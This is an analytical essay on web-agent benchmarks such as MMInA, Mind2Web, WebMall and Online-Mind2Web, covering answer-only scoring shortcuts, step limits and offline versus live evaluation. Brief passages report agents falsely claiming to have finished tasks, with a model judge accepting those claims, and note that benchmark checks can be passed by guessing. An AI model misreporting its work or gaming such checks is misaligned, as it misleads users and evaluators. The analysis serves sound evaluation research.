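The MMInA paper introduces its benchmark with the request "Help me purchase a blue cotton shirt", but an agent can pass all 200 shopping tasks without buying anything, because the test program checks only its written answer. The field for page-state checks is empty in the cake and furniture files, so an agent that ordered the cakes by mistake would still pass if it then answered "red".

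The published examples are also all questions. None of the four tasks above requires a purchase, nor do the two questions about chairs in the MMInA paper. The paper's statistics suggest that the rest of the shopping set is similar. Tian and colleagues classify 35.3% of all hops, or about 1,055, as information seeking. The roughly 850 Wikipedia hops and 200 shopping tasks add up to about 1,050, which suggests that the paper counts the whole shopping set as information seeking.

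"Shopping" therefore refers to the website more than the activity. A high score shows that an agent can find a named product and describe it, but not whether it can choose between offers, fill a basket or pay.

### Wikipedia questions with the answer "no"

The 308 Wikipedia tasks use a January 2024 copy of the site from Kiwix, a project that packages websites for offline reading. In *mmina / wikipedia /12.json*, the question is "Is there a white TV tower in Nanning?" and the stored answer is "No,there isn't". In *mmina / wikipedia /126.json*, the question is whether there are head-to-head stone elephants in Hangzhou, and the stored answer is also no. A language model judges the agent's answer in both tasks.

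An agent can easily answer such a question correctly for the wrong reason. If it never finds the article on Nanning and concludes that there is no white tower, it gets the same score as an agent that read the article and looked at the pictures. Two examples don't show how common this is, but guessing works fairly often on any yes-or-no question, and Tian and colleagues do not report the score for always answering "no".

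The check may also reject correct answers. The stored answer to the elephant question is a full sentence that names the elephants and the city. The judging model does not receive the question, so it may mark a bare "No" as not implying that sentence. On the dataset's page, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation of Wikipedia questions is "not well-defined", which they attribute to the "explainability" of the models without elaborating.

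Even so, these single-hop tasks test reading more directly than the Wikipedia questions in multihop tasks do, because the agent at least has to give an answer. The multihop task in *mmina / normal /104.json* asks whether the Drum Tower of Xi'an has a gate in the centre and, if it does, for a train ticket from Beijing to Xi'an. The required keywords are "train" and "Xi", and matching them doesn't show whether the agent looked at the gate.

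### How two frozen sites shape the headline score

Tian and colleagues present MMInA as a test on evolving, real-world websites. In their list of sites, they identify only the shop as an exception, but the Wikipedia copy is also frozen.

About 218 of GPT-4V's 226 successes, or 96%, came from these two sites. The share was 95% for GPT-4 with captions, and DeepSeek-R1 had no other successes at all. The overall task success rate depends on the two groups of tasks as follows:

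overall rate = (508 × s + 542 × m) / 1,050

An agent that fails every multihop task can still score up to 48.4% overall. All the agents in the original study scored well below that, so their overall rates alone do not show that they could complete even one task on a live website.

Newer models make the problem more obvious. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B completed about 340 of the 508 single-hop tasks. Even if it failed every multihop task, its overall success rate would be 32.4%, well above the 23.07% of the best agent in the original paper.

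Frozen sites are a reasonable choice because the correct answer to a question about the cake box's color will still be "red" next year. But the multihop results, rather than the overall rate, show how agents cope with changing websites.

### Does the agent need to see the pictures?

Tian and colleagues say that all their tasks require both text and images. Comparing their results with and without image captions partly tests this claim. The table gives success rates on the 508 single-hop tasks.

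| Model family | Text only | Text and captions | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4V | 14.37% | 38.58% | 42.91% |
| Gemini-Pro and Gemini-Pro-Vision | 19.09% | 30.12% | 28.94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 21.61% | 47.68% | – |

DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, scored highest, 4.8 points above GPT-4V. It is also newer and was trained to reason at length, so the gap doesn't show whether captions work better than images. DeepSeek-R1 might have beaten GPT-4V by more if it could also take images.

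Comparing models from the same family is fairer. GPT-4V scored 4.3 points higher than GPT-4 given captions, while Gemini-Pro-Vision scored 1.2 points lower than Gemini-Pro given captions. With 508 tasks, the standard error of a difference between two independent scores at this level is about three points, so neither result is clear evidence that one kind of input is better.

Adding captions written by the model BLIP-2 raised GPT-4's score by 24 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 26. Many of the tasks evidently depend on what is in the pictures, but an agent with captions does not have to process the images itself. The scores with captions also suggest that many of the questions are about obvious features, because a short caption is much more likely to mention a red box than to give the number of drawer handles.

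DeepSeek-R1 also completed about 110 tasks with neither captions nor images, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every task needs both text and images. The model may have drawn some of these answers from product names and descriptions, some from its training data, and some from guessing.

*MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in MMSearch, an earlier benchmark in which an agent answers questions about pictures by searching the web. An image search often finds a page whose text contains the answer, so models that cannot process images can compete with those that can. MMInA's shortcuts are different, but in both benchmarks an agent can get the answer without the visual reasoning that the benchmark is supposed to require.

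Tao and colleagues tried to prevent these shortcuts in their own 311 tasks. Annotators took frames from videos and figures from research papers, and rejected pictures that Google's image search could find directly. They wrote questions about something outside the picture, such as a person off-screen or the next goal in a match, and tested the questions on at least two commercial models. If a model could answer without searching, they blurred the helpful part of the picture or dropped the question.

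OpenAI's o3 model still answered 15.1% of the questions correctly without searching. It reached 37.0% with text search and 36.0% when it could search by both text and image. People with a browser and up to 20 minutes per question answered 22.8% correctly. Even with text search alone, o3 had to interpret the picture to know what to search for, but adding image search did not improve its overall score.

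One reason was that o3 did not always search by image when it should have. It got 23 of the easier questions right when Tao and colleagues supplied image-search results, but wrong when it chose its own tools. They inspected ten of the failed runs, and in nine o3 had never searched by image. Similarly, an agent in MMInA may receive the product picture but still answer from the text.

MMInA has no equivalent of the run without search. Giving a model the 508 questions with no browser would show how many it can answer from memory or by guessing. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much of a single-hop score comes from using the websites.

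### Shopping and Information in Mind2Web

Mind2Web also has Shopping and Information domains, but these are groups of websites, and both are scored the same way. The agent never writes an answer, even on an information site, where the task ends once it has clicked and typed its way to the right page. MMInA scores its Wikipedia tasks only on the answer, regardless of the route the agent took.

Comparing the shopping and information scores of an agent fine-tuned on Mind2Web does not show which kind of task it does better, because Deng and colleagues put shopping sites in the training set but held out all the information sites. If such an agent got 50% of steps right on shopping sites and 40% on information sites, the gap could arise because information sites are harder or because the agent was trained on shopping sites.

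To test whether training explains the gap between Shopping and Information, researchers would have to train a second agent on Information sites, with Shopping held out, and see whether the gap reversed. Testing the first agent on unfamiliar shops, as in Cross-Website, would not be enough, because it has still trained on other shops. Readers cannot even compare Shopping with Information using the usual published scores, since Cross-Task and Cross-Website combine shopping with travel and entertainment.

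The problem is smaller for a model that has not trained on Mind2Web. Information and Service can also be compared with each other, because neither is in the training set.

### Recent results on these subsets

Wu and colleagues ran all 508 single-hop tasks from MMInA. Their agents worked from screenshots with numbered labels and had an extra tool for analysing the page's content, whereas Tian and colleagues supplied the accessibility tree. GPT-4o completed about 46% of the two sets combined, compared with a best single-hop score of 27.45% in the original paper. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but a gap this large probably comes more from the differences in tools and judge.

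*Mem-W* reports results for 15 systems on MMInA's shopping tasks and on Information and Service tasks from Mind2Web. Mind2Web tasks count as successes here only if the agent completes them in full, so the figures are not comparable with the step scores in earlier sections. The table shows a selection of the results.

| System | MMInA shopping | Mind2Web Information | Mind2Web Service |
|---|---|---|---|
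| MAI-UI-2B | 2.50% | 19.41% | 21.57% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 5.00% | 8.82% | 30.39% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.00% | 13.73% | 27.45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11.50% | 13.72% | 14.71% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with Mem-W | 40.50% | 22.55% | 26.47% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 18.50% | 5.88% | 15.69% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B with Mem-W | 48.50% | 23.53% | 36.27% |

All 15 systems did better on Service than on Information, often by a factor of two. Nearly all the percentages are consistent with groups of 102 tasks, so a difference of a few points for one system means little. But the consistent direction across systems suggests that these Information tasks are harder. The standard Cross-Domain score combines the two domains and would hide this difference.

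The systems also rank differently on each subset, so a success rate on one is a poor guide to the others. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed only 5% of the MMInA shopping tasks, but it had the highest Service score of any system without added memory. Among the same systems, MAI-UI-2B was last on shopping and first on Information. One possible reason is that the MMInA tasks require a written answer, and a model trained mainly to operate screens may reach the right product without stating its colour.

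Mem-W gives an agent compressed records of earlier runs and of its own progress in the current task. It raised shopping scores by 27 to 30 points and Mind2Web scores by 9 to 21. The larger gain on shopping makes sense if much of the benefit comes from knowing the website. All 200 shopping tasks use the same shop, so a procedure that works for one product will work for many others.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their memory method with the task of naming the colour of a coffee mug. Without memory, Qwen3-VL-8B searched for the mug but never opened its page. With memory, it could draw on an earlier run about a different coffee cup, in which the agent had clicked the first product picture. It did the same and correctly answered "Blue". Clicking the first picture was a useful habit here, but one example does not show how well it would work in a shop with a different layout.

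The data files are of little use for keeping near-copies of the current task out of an agent's memory, because tasks on different subjects can share a template number. The tasks about the cakes, the drawer handles, the tower in Nanning and the train to Xi'an all have template number 348. Researchers therefore have to compare the questions to find which are variants of each other.

### A fuller test of shopping

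*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes much of what MMInA's shopping tasks leave out. It has four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 real product offers between them. The shops have different layouts and categories and describe the same product differently. The 91 tasks include finding every offer for a product, choosing a compatible part, comparing prices and paying at the checkout. One task is to find the cheapest offer for a particular computer motherboard and buy it.

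An agent completes a search task only if it submits the URLs of all the right offers and no others, and a purchase task only if it checks out exactly the right products. The table shows completion rates for agents that received the accessibility tree. Those "with notes" could also record what they found for use in later steps.

| Type of task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with notes | Qwen 3.6 Plus with notes |
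|---|---|---|---|
| Find a specific product | 69.3% | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| Find the cheapest offer | 54.4% | 63.3% | 54.4% |
| Meet a vague request, or find a substitute or compatible part | 64.4% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| Add to the basket or check out | 100% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Find the cheapest offer and buy it | 62.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.4 completed every basket and checkout task, including those that required filling in delivery and billing details. The checkout tasks supply the address of the product page, so the agent does not have to find the product first. Its failures came on tasks that required searching several shops and deciding which offers qualified. MMInA's shopping tasks leave out both the purchase and the comparison between shops, which is harder for current agents than the purchase.

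Many of the failed searches were nearly right. When GPT-5.4 looked for specific products without notes, on average 90% of the offers it submitted were correct, and it found 80% of those it should have found. A missed offer would matter little to a shopper who only wants somewhere to buy the product, but it could be the cheapest.

WebMall is less informative about vision. Adding screenshots to the accessibility tree lowered GPT-5.4's completion rate from 69.3% to 52.3% on specific-product tasks and from 54.4% to 43.3% on cheapest-offer tasks. Electronics shoppers can usually decide from model numbers, specifications and prices, which are all in the text. People choosing a jacket or a chair rely more on pictures, and MMInA's questions are closer to what they do.

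The results for complete purchases are based on very few tasks. The percentages are consistent with a total of eight, in which case 75.0% means six successful purchases, and GPT-5.4's results with and without notes differ by only one task.

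## Step limits and runs that reach them

An agent tested on Mind2Web cannot run out of steps. If the annotator's recording has seven actions, the agent makes seven predictions and the task ends. A wrong prediction counts as a failed step but doesn't make the task longer.

A task in a working browser has no fixed length, because an agent that opens the wrong page needs extra steps to get back. Interactive tests therefore need a step limit, and the limit can change the score considerably.

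### How a run ends

In the simplest tests, such as those in *WebGym* (2026), a training environment for web agents, a run ends when the agent gives an answer or reaches the step limit.

WebArena's test program allows 30 steps by default, but it also tries to catch hopeless runs early. It ends a run if the agent does any of the following:

- gives three replies in a row that the program cannot read as actions;
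- chooses the same action three times in a row;
- repeats the same typing action three times at any point in the run, even with other actions in between.

These rules catch only the simplest loops. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4V had to compare two makeup palettes open in separate tabs and spent most of the run switching between them. An agent that alternates like this never chooses the same action three times in a row, so it can continue until the limit. The rules can also end a sound run. The program compares actions without checking whether the page has changed, so it could stop an agent that was scrolling down a long page.

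When a run reaches the step limit in WebArena, the program issues a stop action for the agent and then checks the result as usual. The run can still pass if, for example, the task was to post on a forum and the post is there. If the task needed a written answer, the run fails because the agent has not given one. The share of runs that reach the limit can therefore be larger than the share of maximum-step failures.

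Tian and colleagues do not state a step limit for MMInA. They took their display settings and answer checks from WebArena, and the agent's actions from VisualWebArena, which builds on WebArena. A 30-step limit with the same stopping rules is therefore a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

Runs on live websites can also end because of time limits or connection problems. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that works on live sites from screenshots and has both a time limit and a step limit. If the browser disconnects, the task counts as a failure. In earlier tests, repeated access or connection errors ended 4 of 305 runs before the agent had taken a step, so the developers added more retries.

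### How far 30 steps would go on MMInA

The average MMInA task has 2.85 hops and takes 12.9 actions. Tian and colleagues show the average actions for each number of hops only in a chart, whose scale ends at 30, so the table gives two rough estimates. One assumes 4.5 actions per hop at every length. The other is a straight line through the overall average that reaches 30 actions at ten hops, about the most the chart can show.

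| Hops | Actions at 4.5 per hop | Actions on the straight line | Steps to spare with a limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 19–21 |
| 5 | 23 | 18 | 7–12 |
| 10 | 45 | 30 | None |

The real averages don't rise steadily with the number of hops, since Tian and colleagues report that four-hop tasks take more actions than five-hop tasks, but the estimates are good enough to show the problem. With a limit of 30 steps, an agent could waste well over half of them on a two-hop task and still finish. On a typical ten-hop task it might have no room for a mistake, particularly as the recorded actions probably follow the annotators' shortest routes.

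The human results suggest that people, at least, were allowed more than 30 steps. Tian and colleagues include 86 tasks with eight to ten hops, about a third of all tasks with five or more. People who had never seen the tasks completed 88.12% of those with five or more hops, which would have been impossible if a step limit had ruled out most of the 86. If agents were limited to 30 steps, the limit would explain some of the gap between people and agents on the longest tasks.

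The step limit hardly matters for the original agents. GPT-4V passed a third hop in only one multihop task, so it almost never reached the later hops, where it might have run out of steps. A stronger agent could get much further and then fail because of the limit.

### Five causes of the same failure

A maximum-step failure records only that the agent had not finished in time. At least five different problems can lead to it:

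- The agent repeats itself. In one VisualWebArena task, GPT-4V had to add South Korea's country code to a phone number. It typed the corrected number without deleting the old one, and kept trying to fix the result until it reached the limit.
- The agent wanders between websites. Tian and colleagues found that agents which failed on the right site often moved to another one on the list instead of trying again.
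- The agent does not notice that it has finished part of the task. MMInA's instructions explain when each hop is complete, but some agents stayed on a site after completing the hop there.
- The agent is making sound progress too slowly. It may be reading the right pages and collecting the right facts, but need 40 steps where the limit is 30.
- The website blocks the agent. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents on live websites, the largest group of failures came from pages that did not load, access restrictions and CAPTCHAs. The agents' strategies in these runs were usually reasonable.

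A higher step limit would help a slow agent but would do little for one that is stuck in a loop or facing a CAPTCHA it cannot solve.

Several causes can also occur in one run. Kerboua and colleagues allowed 50 steps on WebArena-Pro and found that unsuccessful runs clustered at exactly 50. They describe how an agent can search repeatedly for the wrong thing and use up its steps before completing a required action. Blaming the limit alone for such a failure would be misleading, because the agent was already searching for the wrong thing.

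### Wandering in MMInA

In tasks of two to four hops, some agents passed more hops without image captions than with them, yet completed very few tasks. After examining the agents' runs, Tian and colleagues concluded that this happened because agents with too little information tended to "wander" through the hops. The wandering often became an endless loop in which the agent lost track of the request. Such an agent might pass some hops and still fail the task.

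The explanation fits Gemini-Pro better than GPT-4:

| Agent, tasks of 2–4 hops | Hops passed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro, text only | 34.12% | 0.76% |
| Gemini-Pro with captions | 11.09% | 1.52% |
| GPT-4, text only | 30.56% | 9.09% |
| GPT-4 with captions | 20.70% | 3.79% |

Without captions, Gemini-Pro passed three times as many hops but completed half as many tasks, though the task counts are tiny (about two versus four). GPT-4 passed more hops and completed more tasks without captions. It should have completed fewer tasks if missing information had made it wander.

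Even for Gemini-Pro, the scores alone don't show whether the agent wandered or stopped too early after the first hop. The number of runs that reached the step limit would help answer this, but the paper does not report it.

If MMInA does use WebArena's stopping rules, they would also affect its single-hop and multihop tasks differently. An agent that repeated the same click on a single-hop task's only website would soon trigger the rule for repeated actions. An agent that moved between sites on a multihop task would be less likely to trigger that rule and could continue until the step limit. The same lack of progress would then be recorded as an early stop in single-hop tasks and as a maximum-step failure in multihop tasks.

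### What the cut-off share adds

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks with a limit of 30 steps per task, and a run cut off at the limit counts as a failure.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 40 | 40 |
| Stops with the wrong result | 25 | 55 |
| Reaches the limit | 35 | 5 |
| Possible success rate without a limit | 40–75% | 40–45% |

Both agents have a success rate of 40%. Without a limit, Agent A would still succeed in those 40 runs and fail in the 25 where it stopped wrongly. Its rate would be between 40%, if all 35 unfinished runs failed, and 75%, if they all succeeded. Agent B has only five unfinished runs, so more steps could raise its rate to 45% at most.

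If s is the success rate and c is the share of runs that reached the limit and failed, the success rate without a limit lies between s and s + c. This assumes that the agent would behave the same way up to the old limit, which may not hold if it knows how many steps remain.

For the calculation, c must also exclude runs that reached the limit but still passed, as can happen in WebArena. Extra steps could even make those runs fail. On VisualWebArena, a GPT-4 agent put the right poster on a wish list and then removed it because the page didn't mention the waves it was looking for. If the limit had stopped the agent just after it added the poster, the run would have passed.

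Researchers could narrow Agent A's wide range without repeating the whole test. They could pick ten of the 35 unfinished runs at random and let them continue to 60 steps. If four succeeded, the estimated success rate at 60 steps would be 40% plus four tenths of 35%, or 54%. A sample of ten gives only a rough estimate, but it is better than counting all 35 runs as tasks the agent could not do.

An agent's rule for stopping also affects how its failures divide between wrong stops and cut-offs. Microsoft found that the model behind its agent Webwright often claimed success without having finished, so it made the agent run a final script and pass its own check before stopping, or try again if the check failed. This should reduce wrong stops, but an agent that can't pass the check will use more steps and may reach the limit instead.

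### What happens when the limit changes

The clearest evidence that a step limit can lower scores comes from *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), whose 200 tasks on live websites are much longer than MMInA's. The researchers based 90 tasks on people's browsing histories, wrote 30 themselves and had a language model generate the other 80. In one task, the agent must list ten knee surgeons in New York and leave each surgeon's profile page open in a tab. A run succeeds only if a model judge finds that it meets every requirement.

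With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model Jang and colleagues tested, completed 44.5% of the tasks and reached the limit on 39%. By the formula above, its success rate without a limit could be as high as 83.5%. When they raised the limit to 200 steps, it completed tasks at a much higher rate, which suggests that many of the runs cut off at 100 steps could have succeeded with more.

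Opus 4.6 often kept researching until it reached the step limit, without creating the document the user wanted. This happened in 6 of the 12 runs in which it met none of the requirements. GPT-5.4 more often gave up. In 4 of the 7 runs in which it met no requirements, it wrote a detailed and correct plan, then ended the run after a few steps. A higher step limit would help with Opus 4.6's typical failure but not with GPT-5.4 stopping early.

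The results within the first 100 steps gave little sign that a higher limit would make such a difference. Jang and colleagues plotted the share of tasks each model had completed after a given number of steps. The curves rose steadily between about 20 and 70 steps and flattened after about 80, probably because the tasks fell into two groups. Opus 4.6 completed 97.8% of the easy tasks within the limit but only 11.0% of the hard ones, many of which probably need more than 100 steps. A flat curve just below the limit therefore does not rule out gains from more steps.

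More steps don't help every agent. Jang and colleagues also gave a Qwen 3.5 model 200 steps, and it did not improve in the same way. The gap between the two models was therefore wider at 200 steps than at 100.

*Back to Basics* (2026) tests more directly whether a weak agent benefits from continuing. It trained an agent on short exercises that each practised one or two basic web skills, then gave it whole tasks from WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, with a limit of 40 steps. Before training, the agent reached the limit in 56% of its runs. Training made it stop too early, and half of its runs afterwards ended within eight steps.

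They then repeated the training without the final "done" step of each exercise. The new agent reached the limit in 96% of its runs. Its success rate was 22.5%, compared with 20.3% for the agent that stopped early, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new agent also had less practice at giving answers, which could have lowered its success rate, but it did no better on a separate set of 41 tasks that needed no answer (39.8% against 41.5%).

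These figures also show why a run cut off at the step limit should not automatically count as a failure. Only 4% of the runs ended before the limit, so at least 18.5 percentage points of the agent's 22.5% success rate must come from runs that reached it. If the researchers had counted every such run as a failure, the success rate would have been at most 4%.

Smaller changes to the limit may have little effect on how methods compare. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared a plain agent with agents that build up skills or memories as they work. On three WebArena sites, the researchers raised the limit from 15 to 20 steps for the plain agent and from 10 to 15 for the others. All the methods improved, but their ranking stayed largely the same. With the higher limits, the plain agent completed 48.6% of tasks using an average of 106,200 tokens per task,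 while ASI, which builds up skills, completed 47.4% using 145,600.

The plain agent had five more steps than its rivals in both rounds, so a different method might have won if the step limits had been equal. The researchers were interested in cost, and the plain agent used fewer tokens even with the extra steps.

A higher step limit may also have no effect because something else ends the run first. The *WebFovea* agent often reached its time limit before its step limit, since every step includes a model call and a page load. *WebFovea* reports that raising either limit without the other made little difference. If a paper gives only the step limit, readers can't tell whether a time limit was ending runs.

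### Should a limit count against an agent?

There is a good case for counting a run that reaches the step limit as a failure, because someone who asks an agent to find a hotel cares how long it takes and what it costs. Jang and colleagues estimate that 100 steps with Opus 4.6 take about 30 minutes and cost about $2.50, and note that few people would wait that long for tasks like these. Running all 200 tasks to the limit would cost about $500, and doubling the number of steps could double the bill. An agent that succeeds after 200 steps is less useful than one that succeeds after 50, but without a limit both would get the same score.

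A step limit also makes it harder to succeed by trial and error. MMInA doesn't penalize visits to unnecessary pages, so an agent with unlimited steps could pass some of the Wikipedia hops by opening one article after another until it reached the right address.

The step limits in current use are not based on any agreed view of how many steps are too many. On WebArena, Gan and colleagues allowed 25 steps, and *WebChallenger* (2026) allowed 30. The study of skills and memories used limits from 10 to 20 on tasks from the same benchmark. None of these limits is obviously wrong, but an agent that usually needs 22 steps to finish a task would usually run out of steps in the third study and not in the first two.

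A step also doesn't represent a fixed amount of work. In *Odysseys*, Opus 4.6 took one action per model call, while GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 and once took 24. Both were limited to 100 calls, so GPT-5.4 could carry out about twice as many actions. The agent in *WebChallenger* explores each website for up to 12 hours and 500 pages before it starts on the tasks. This exploration doesn't count towards its 30-step limit, although it is significant extra work if the agent uses the site only once.

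Jang and colleagues tried to include cost in the score itself. For N tasks, they calculate:

trajectory efficiency = (s_1/n_1 + s_2/n_2 + … + s_N/n_N) / N

Here s_i is the share of requirements that the agent met in task i, and n_i is the number of steps it took. GPT-5.4 scored 1.15% and Opus 4.6 scored 1.06%, although Opus 4.6 had the higher task success rate. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini also scored higher than Opus 4.6, at 1.12%, while completing only 10.5% of the tasks. An agent can score well on this measure by doing the easy parts of a task quickly and then stopping, so it cannot replace the success rate.

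In a benchmark like MMInA, whose tasks range from one hop to ten, a single step limit is generous for the short tasks and may make the long ones impossible. A limit of three times the recorded number of actions would suit both better. The two-hop task about the fountain in Sydney, which has five recorded actions, would get 15 steps, and a task with 30 recorded actions would get 90.

Researchers can also avoid depending on one limit by setting it high and reporting the success rate after 15, 30, 60 and 100 steps of the same runs. Readers who care about cost can then look at the 30-step result, and readers who want to know what the agent can eventually do can look at the 100-step result, along with the share of runs still unfinished.

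## The same tasks on saved pages and on live websites

Zheng and colleagues tested four agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, both offline, against the recordings, and on live websites. The offline scores predicted live performance badly. Of the three agents that worked without human help, the one with the best offline scores came last on the live sites.

### Ninety tasks, tested both ways

The tasks came from all three Mind2Web test sets. Zheng and colleagues updated the dates in requests such as flight searches, and replaced any task that was no longer possible because a website had changed. In the live test, a program carried out each agent's actions in a browser. A person watched for harmful actions, such as placing an order, and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

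Two of the agents, Flan-T5-XL and GPT-4, read pages as text. Of these, only Flan-T5-XL had been trained on Mind2Web's recordings. The other two were versions of SeeAct, which uses GPT-4V and screenshots. In one version, the model picked each element from a list. In the other, the model described the element and a person found it.

The table gives the share of whole tasks completed. Strict offline scores require every step to match the recording, while lenient ones allow one wrong step.

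| Agent | Offline, no errors | Offline, one error allowed | Live | 95% interval, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% | 5–17% |
| GPT-4 | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 8–22% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% | 28–48% |
| SeeAct with human grounding | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% | 41–61% |

The intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, give the rough range of true success rates compatible with a result on 90 tasks. They are wide, and the calculation assumes that the tasks are independent.

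Flan-T5-XL completed more tasks than GPT-4 under strict offline scoring (four versus one) but fewer on live sites (eight versus 12). Differences of three or four tasks could easily be due to chance, so this reversal is weak evidence on its own.

The reversal between Flan-T5-XL and SeeAct with GPT-4V is much more convincing. With one error allowed, Flan-T5-XL completed 22 tasks offline and SeeAct completed 11. On live sites, SeeAct completed 34 and Flan-T5-XL completed eight. A developer who chose the agent with the higher offline score would have picked the one that succeeded less than a quarter as often on live sites.

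### Why the order changed

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap between offline and live scores to the single recorded path, which makes other valid solutions count as errors.

SeeAct completed 34 of 90 tasks live, but only 11 of its 90 offline attempts had at most one mismatch with the recording. If the two sets of tasks were identical, at least 23 of its live successes were on tasks where its offline attempt had departed from the recording at two or more steps. Offline scoring that allows one mismatch would therefore still count most of the tasks it completed live as failures.

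Flan-T5-XL probably gained from the same bias, because the same pool of annotators made both its training recordings and the test recordings. It could learn their habits, such as whether to use a menu or the search bar, and an agent that shares those habits scores higher offline.

The agent made at most one error on each of 22 tasks offline, but completed only eight of them on live sites. On a live site, the agent has to continue from wherever a mistake took it, and the site may have changed since the task was recorded.

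GPT-4V had some ability to recover from errors. In one example, it noticed that a mobile phone number was in the wrong format and described an action to correct it. Such a correction can help an agent on a live site, but offline scoring counts it as an error unless the annotator did the same.

All four agents did worse on tasks with more recorded actions. The gap between the two versions of SeeAct also widened on longer tasks, because one click on the wrong element can cause later steps to fail.

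### Checkpoints in Mind2Web-Live

Having a person judge every live run is slow. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the person with a program that checks whether an agent passes "key nodes", which are checkpoints that every route to the goal has to include.

One example task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The agent has to reach the page of upcoming films, filter the films by genre and sort them by popularity. It can reach the page from the site's home page or a search engine, and it can filter and sort in either order. Where possible, the program checks the page's address, which is less likely to change than the layout. Other checkpoints test which element the agent used or what value it entered.

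Pan and colleagues built the resulting benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, from 780 Mind2Web tasks that did not mention specific dates or times. They discarded 96 that were no longer possible and another 142 that were ambiguous or had no clear checkpoints. This left 542 tasks, with an average of 4.5 checkpoints each. The test set contains 104 of them. The remaining tasks tend to have a well-defined route, which may make them easier than those left out.

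An agent completes a task if it passes every checkpoint. The best agent in the original study, based on GPT-4, passed 48.8% of the checkpoints and completed 23.1% of the tasks.

Checking only the last checkpoint would have been much less reliable. Pan and colleagues reviewed the test set and found that reaching the last checkpoint proved the task complete in only 46 of the 104 tasks. In the others, an agent could reach it without meeting some earlier requirement.

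They also repeated the comparison between offline and live testing, using 40 tasks. They tested MindAct, the agent that Deng and colleagues trained on Mind2Web in 2023, against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Agent | Steps right, offline | Tasks completed, offline | Checkpoints passed, live | Tasks completed, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 10.0% | 25.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 2.5% | 35.4% | 10.0% |
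| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 5.0% | 41.1% | 10.0% |

MindAct ranked first offline and last on live sites, as Flan-T5-XL had in the earlier experiment. The live task scores are three successes against four, too small a difference to be evidence by itself. The checkpoint scores are better evidence because the 40 tasks contain about 180 checkpoints, and MindAct was well behind on them. But the live test took place about a year after MindAct was trained, so changes to the websites may have hurt it more than the other two.

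### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues published another live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, in 2025, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. They took 167 tasks unchanged from Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, added 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones for popular websites. They left out ambiguous requests, tasks that were no longer possible and sites protected by CAPTCHAs.

The tasks fall into three levels according to how many steps a person needed. There are 83 easy tasks (up to five steps), 143 medium ones (six to ten) and 74 hard ones (11 or more).

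Each agent started on the specified website and was told not to use Google. At least two people judged every run from the request, the actions and the screenshots, and another person settled any disagreement. The table compares their verdicts with those of WebJudge, a model judge that the same researchers built and that runs here on OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Agent | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, WebJudge | Runs on which they agree |
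|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

SeeAct, which dates from early 2024, did as well as two newer agents and slightly better than a third. Only Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 clearly outperformed it. Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks and Claude 90.4%, but both did much worse on the rest.

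More than half of Operator's errors (57.7%) involved filters or sorting. It often overlooked a numerical or time limit in the request, or entered the wrong range. It also took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

### Why earlier live scores were too high

The developers of Operator and Browser Use reported success rates close to 90% on the live benchmark WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, human judges found that Operator completed 61.3% of tasks and Browser Use completed 30.0%.

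One reason is that WebVoyager's tasks are easier. They cover only 15 websites, and a language model wrote many of them using modified Mind2Web tasks as examples. The simple search agent that solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample solved 22% of an Online-Mind2Web sample. In the second sample, it solved about half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

The other reason is WebVoyager's model judge, which reads the agent's final message. Agents sometimes claim there to have done things they did not do, and the judge treats these claims as true. Browser Use's developers had relied on this judge for their score.

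The judge probably doesn't explain the whole drop. On Online-Mind2Web, the same judging method, running on GPT-4o, disagreed with people on 28.7% of Browser Use's runs. Even if every disagreement was a failure marked as a success, the judge would have raised the agent's score only from 30% to about 59%. If it was about as accurate on WebVoyager, most of the remaining 30 points must come from WebVoyager's easier tasks or other differences between the tests.

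### How a model judge reads a run

A live run can include dozens of pages, and the evidence of success may be on any of them. WebJudge works through a run in three stages:

1. From the request alone, a model lists the requirements. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and a minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set score.
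3. The model receives the request, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

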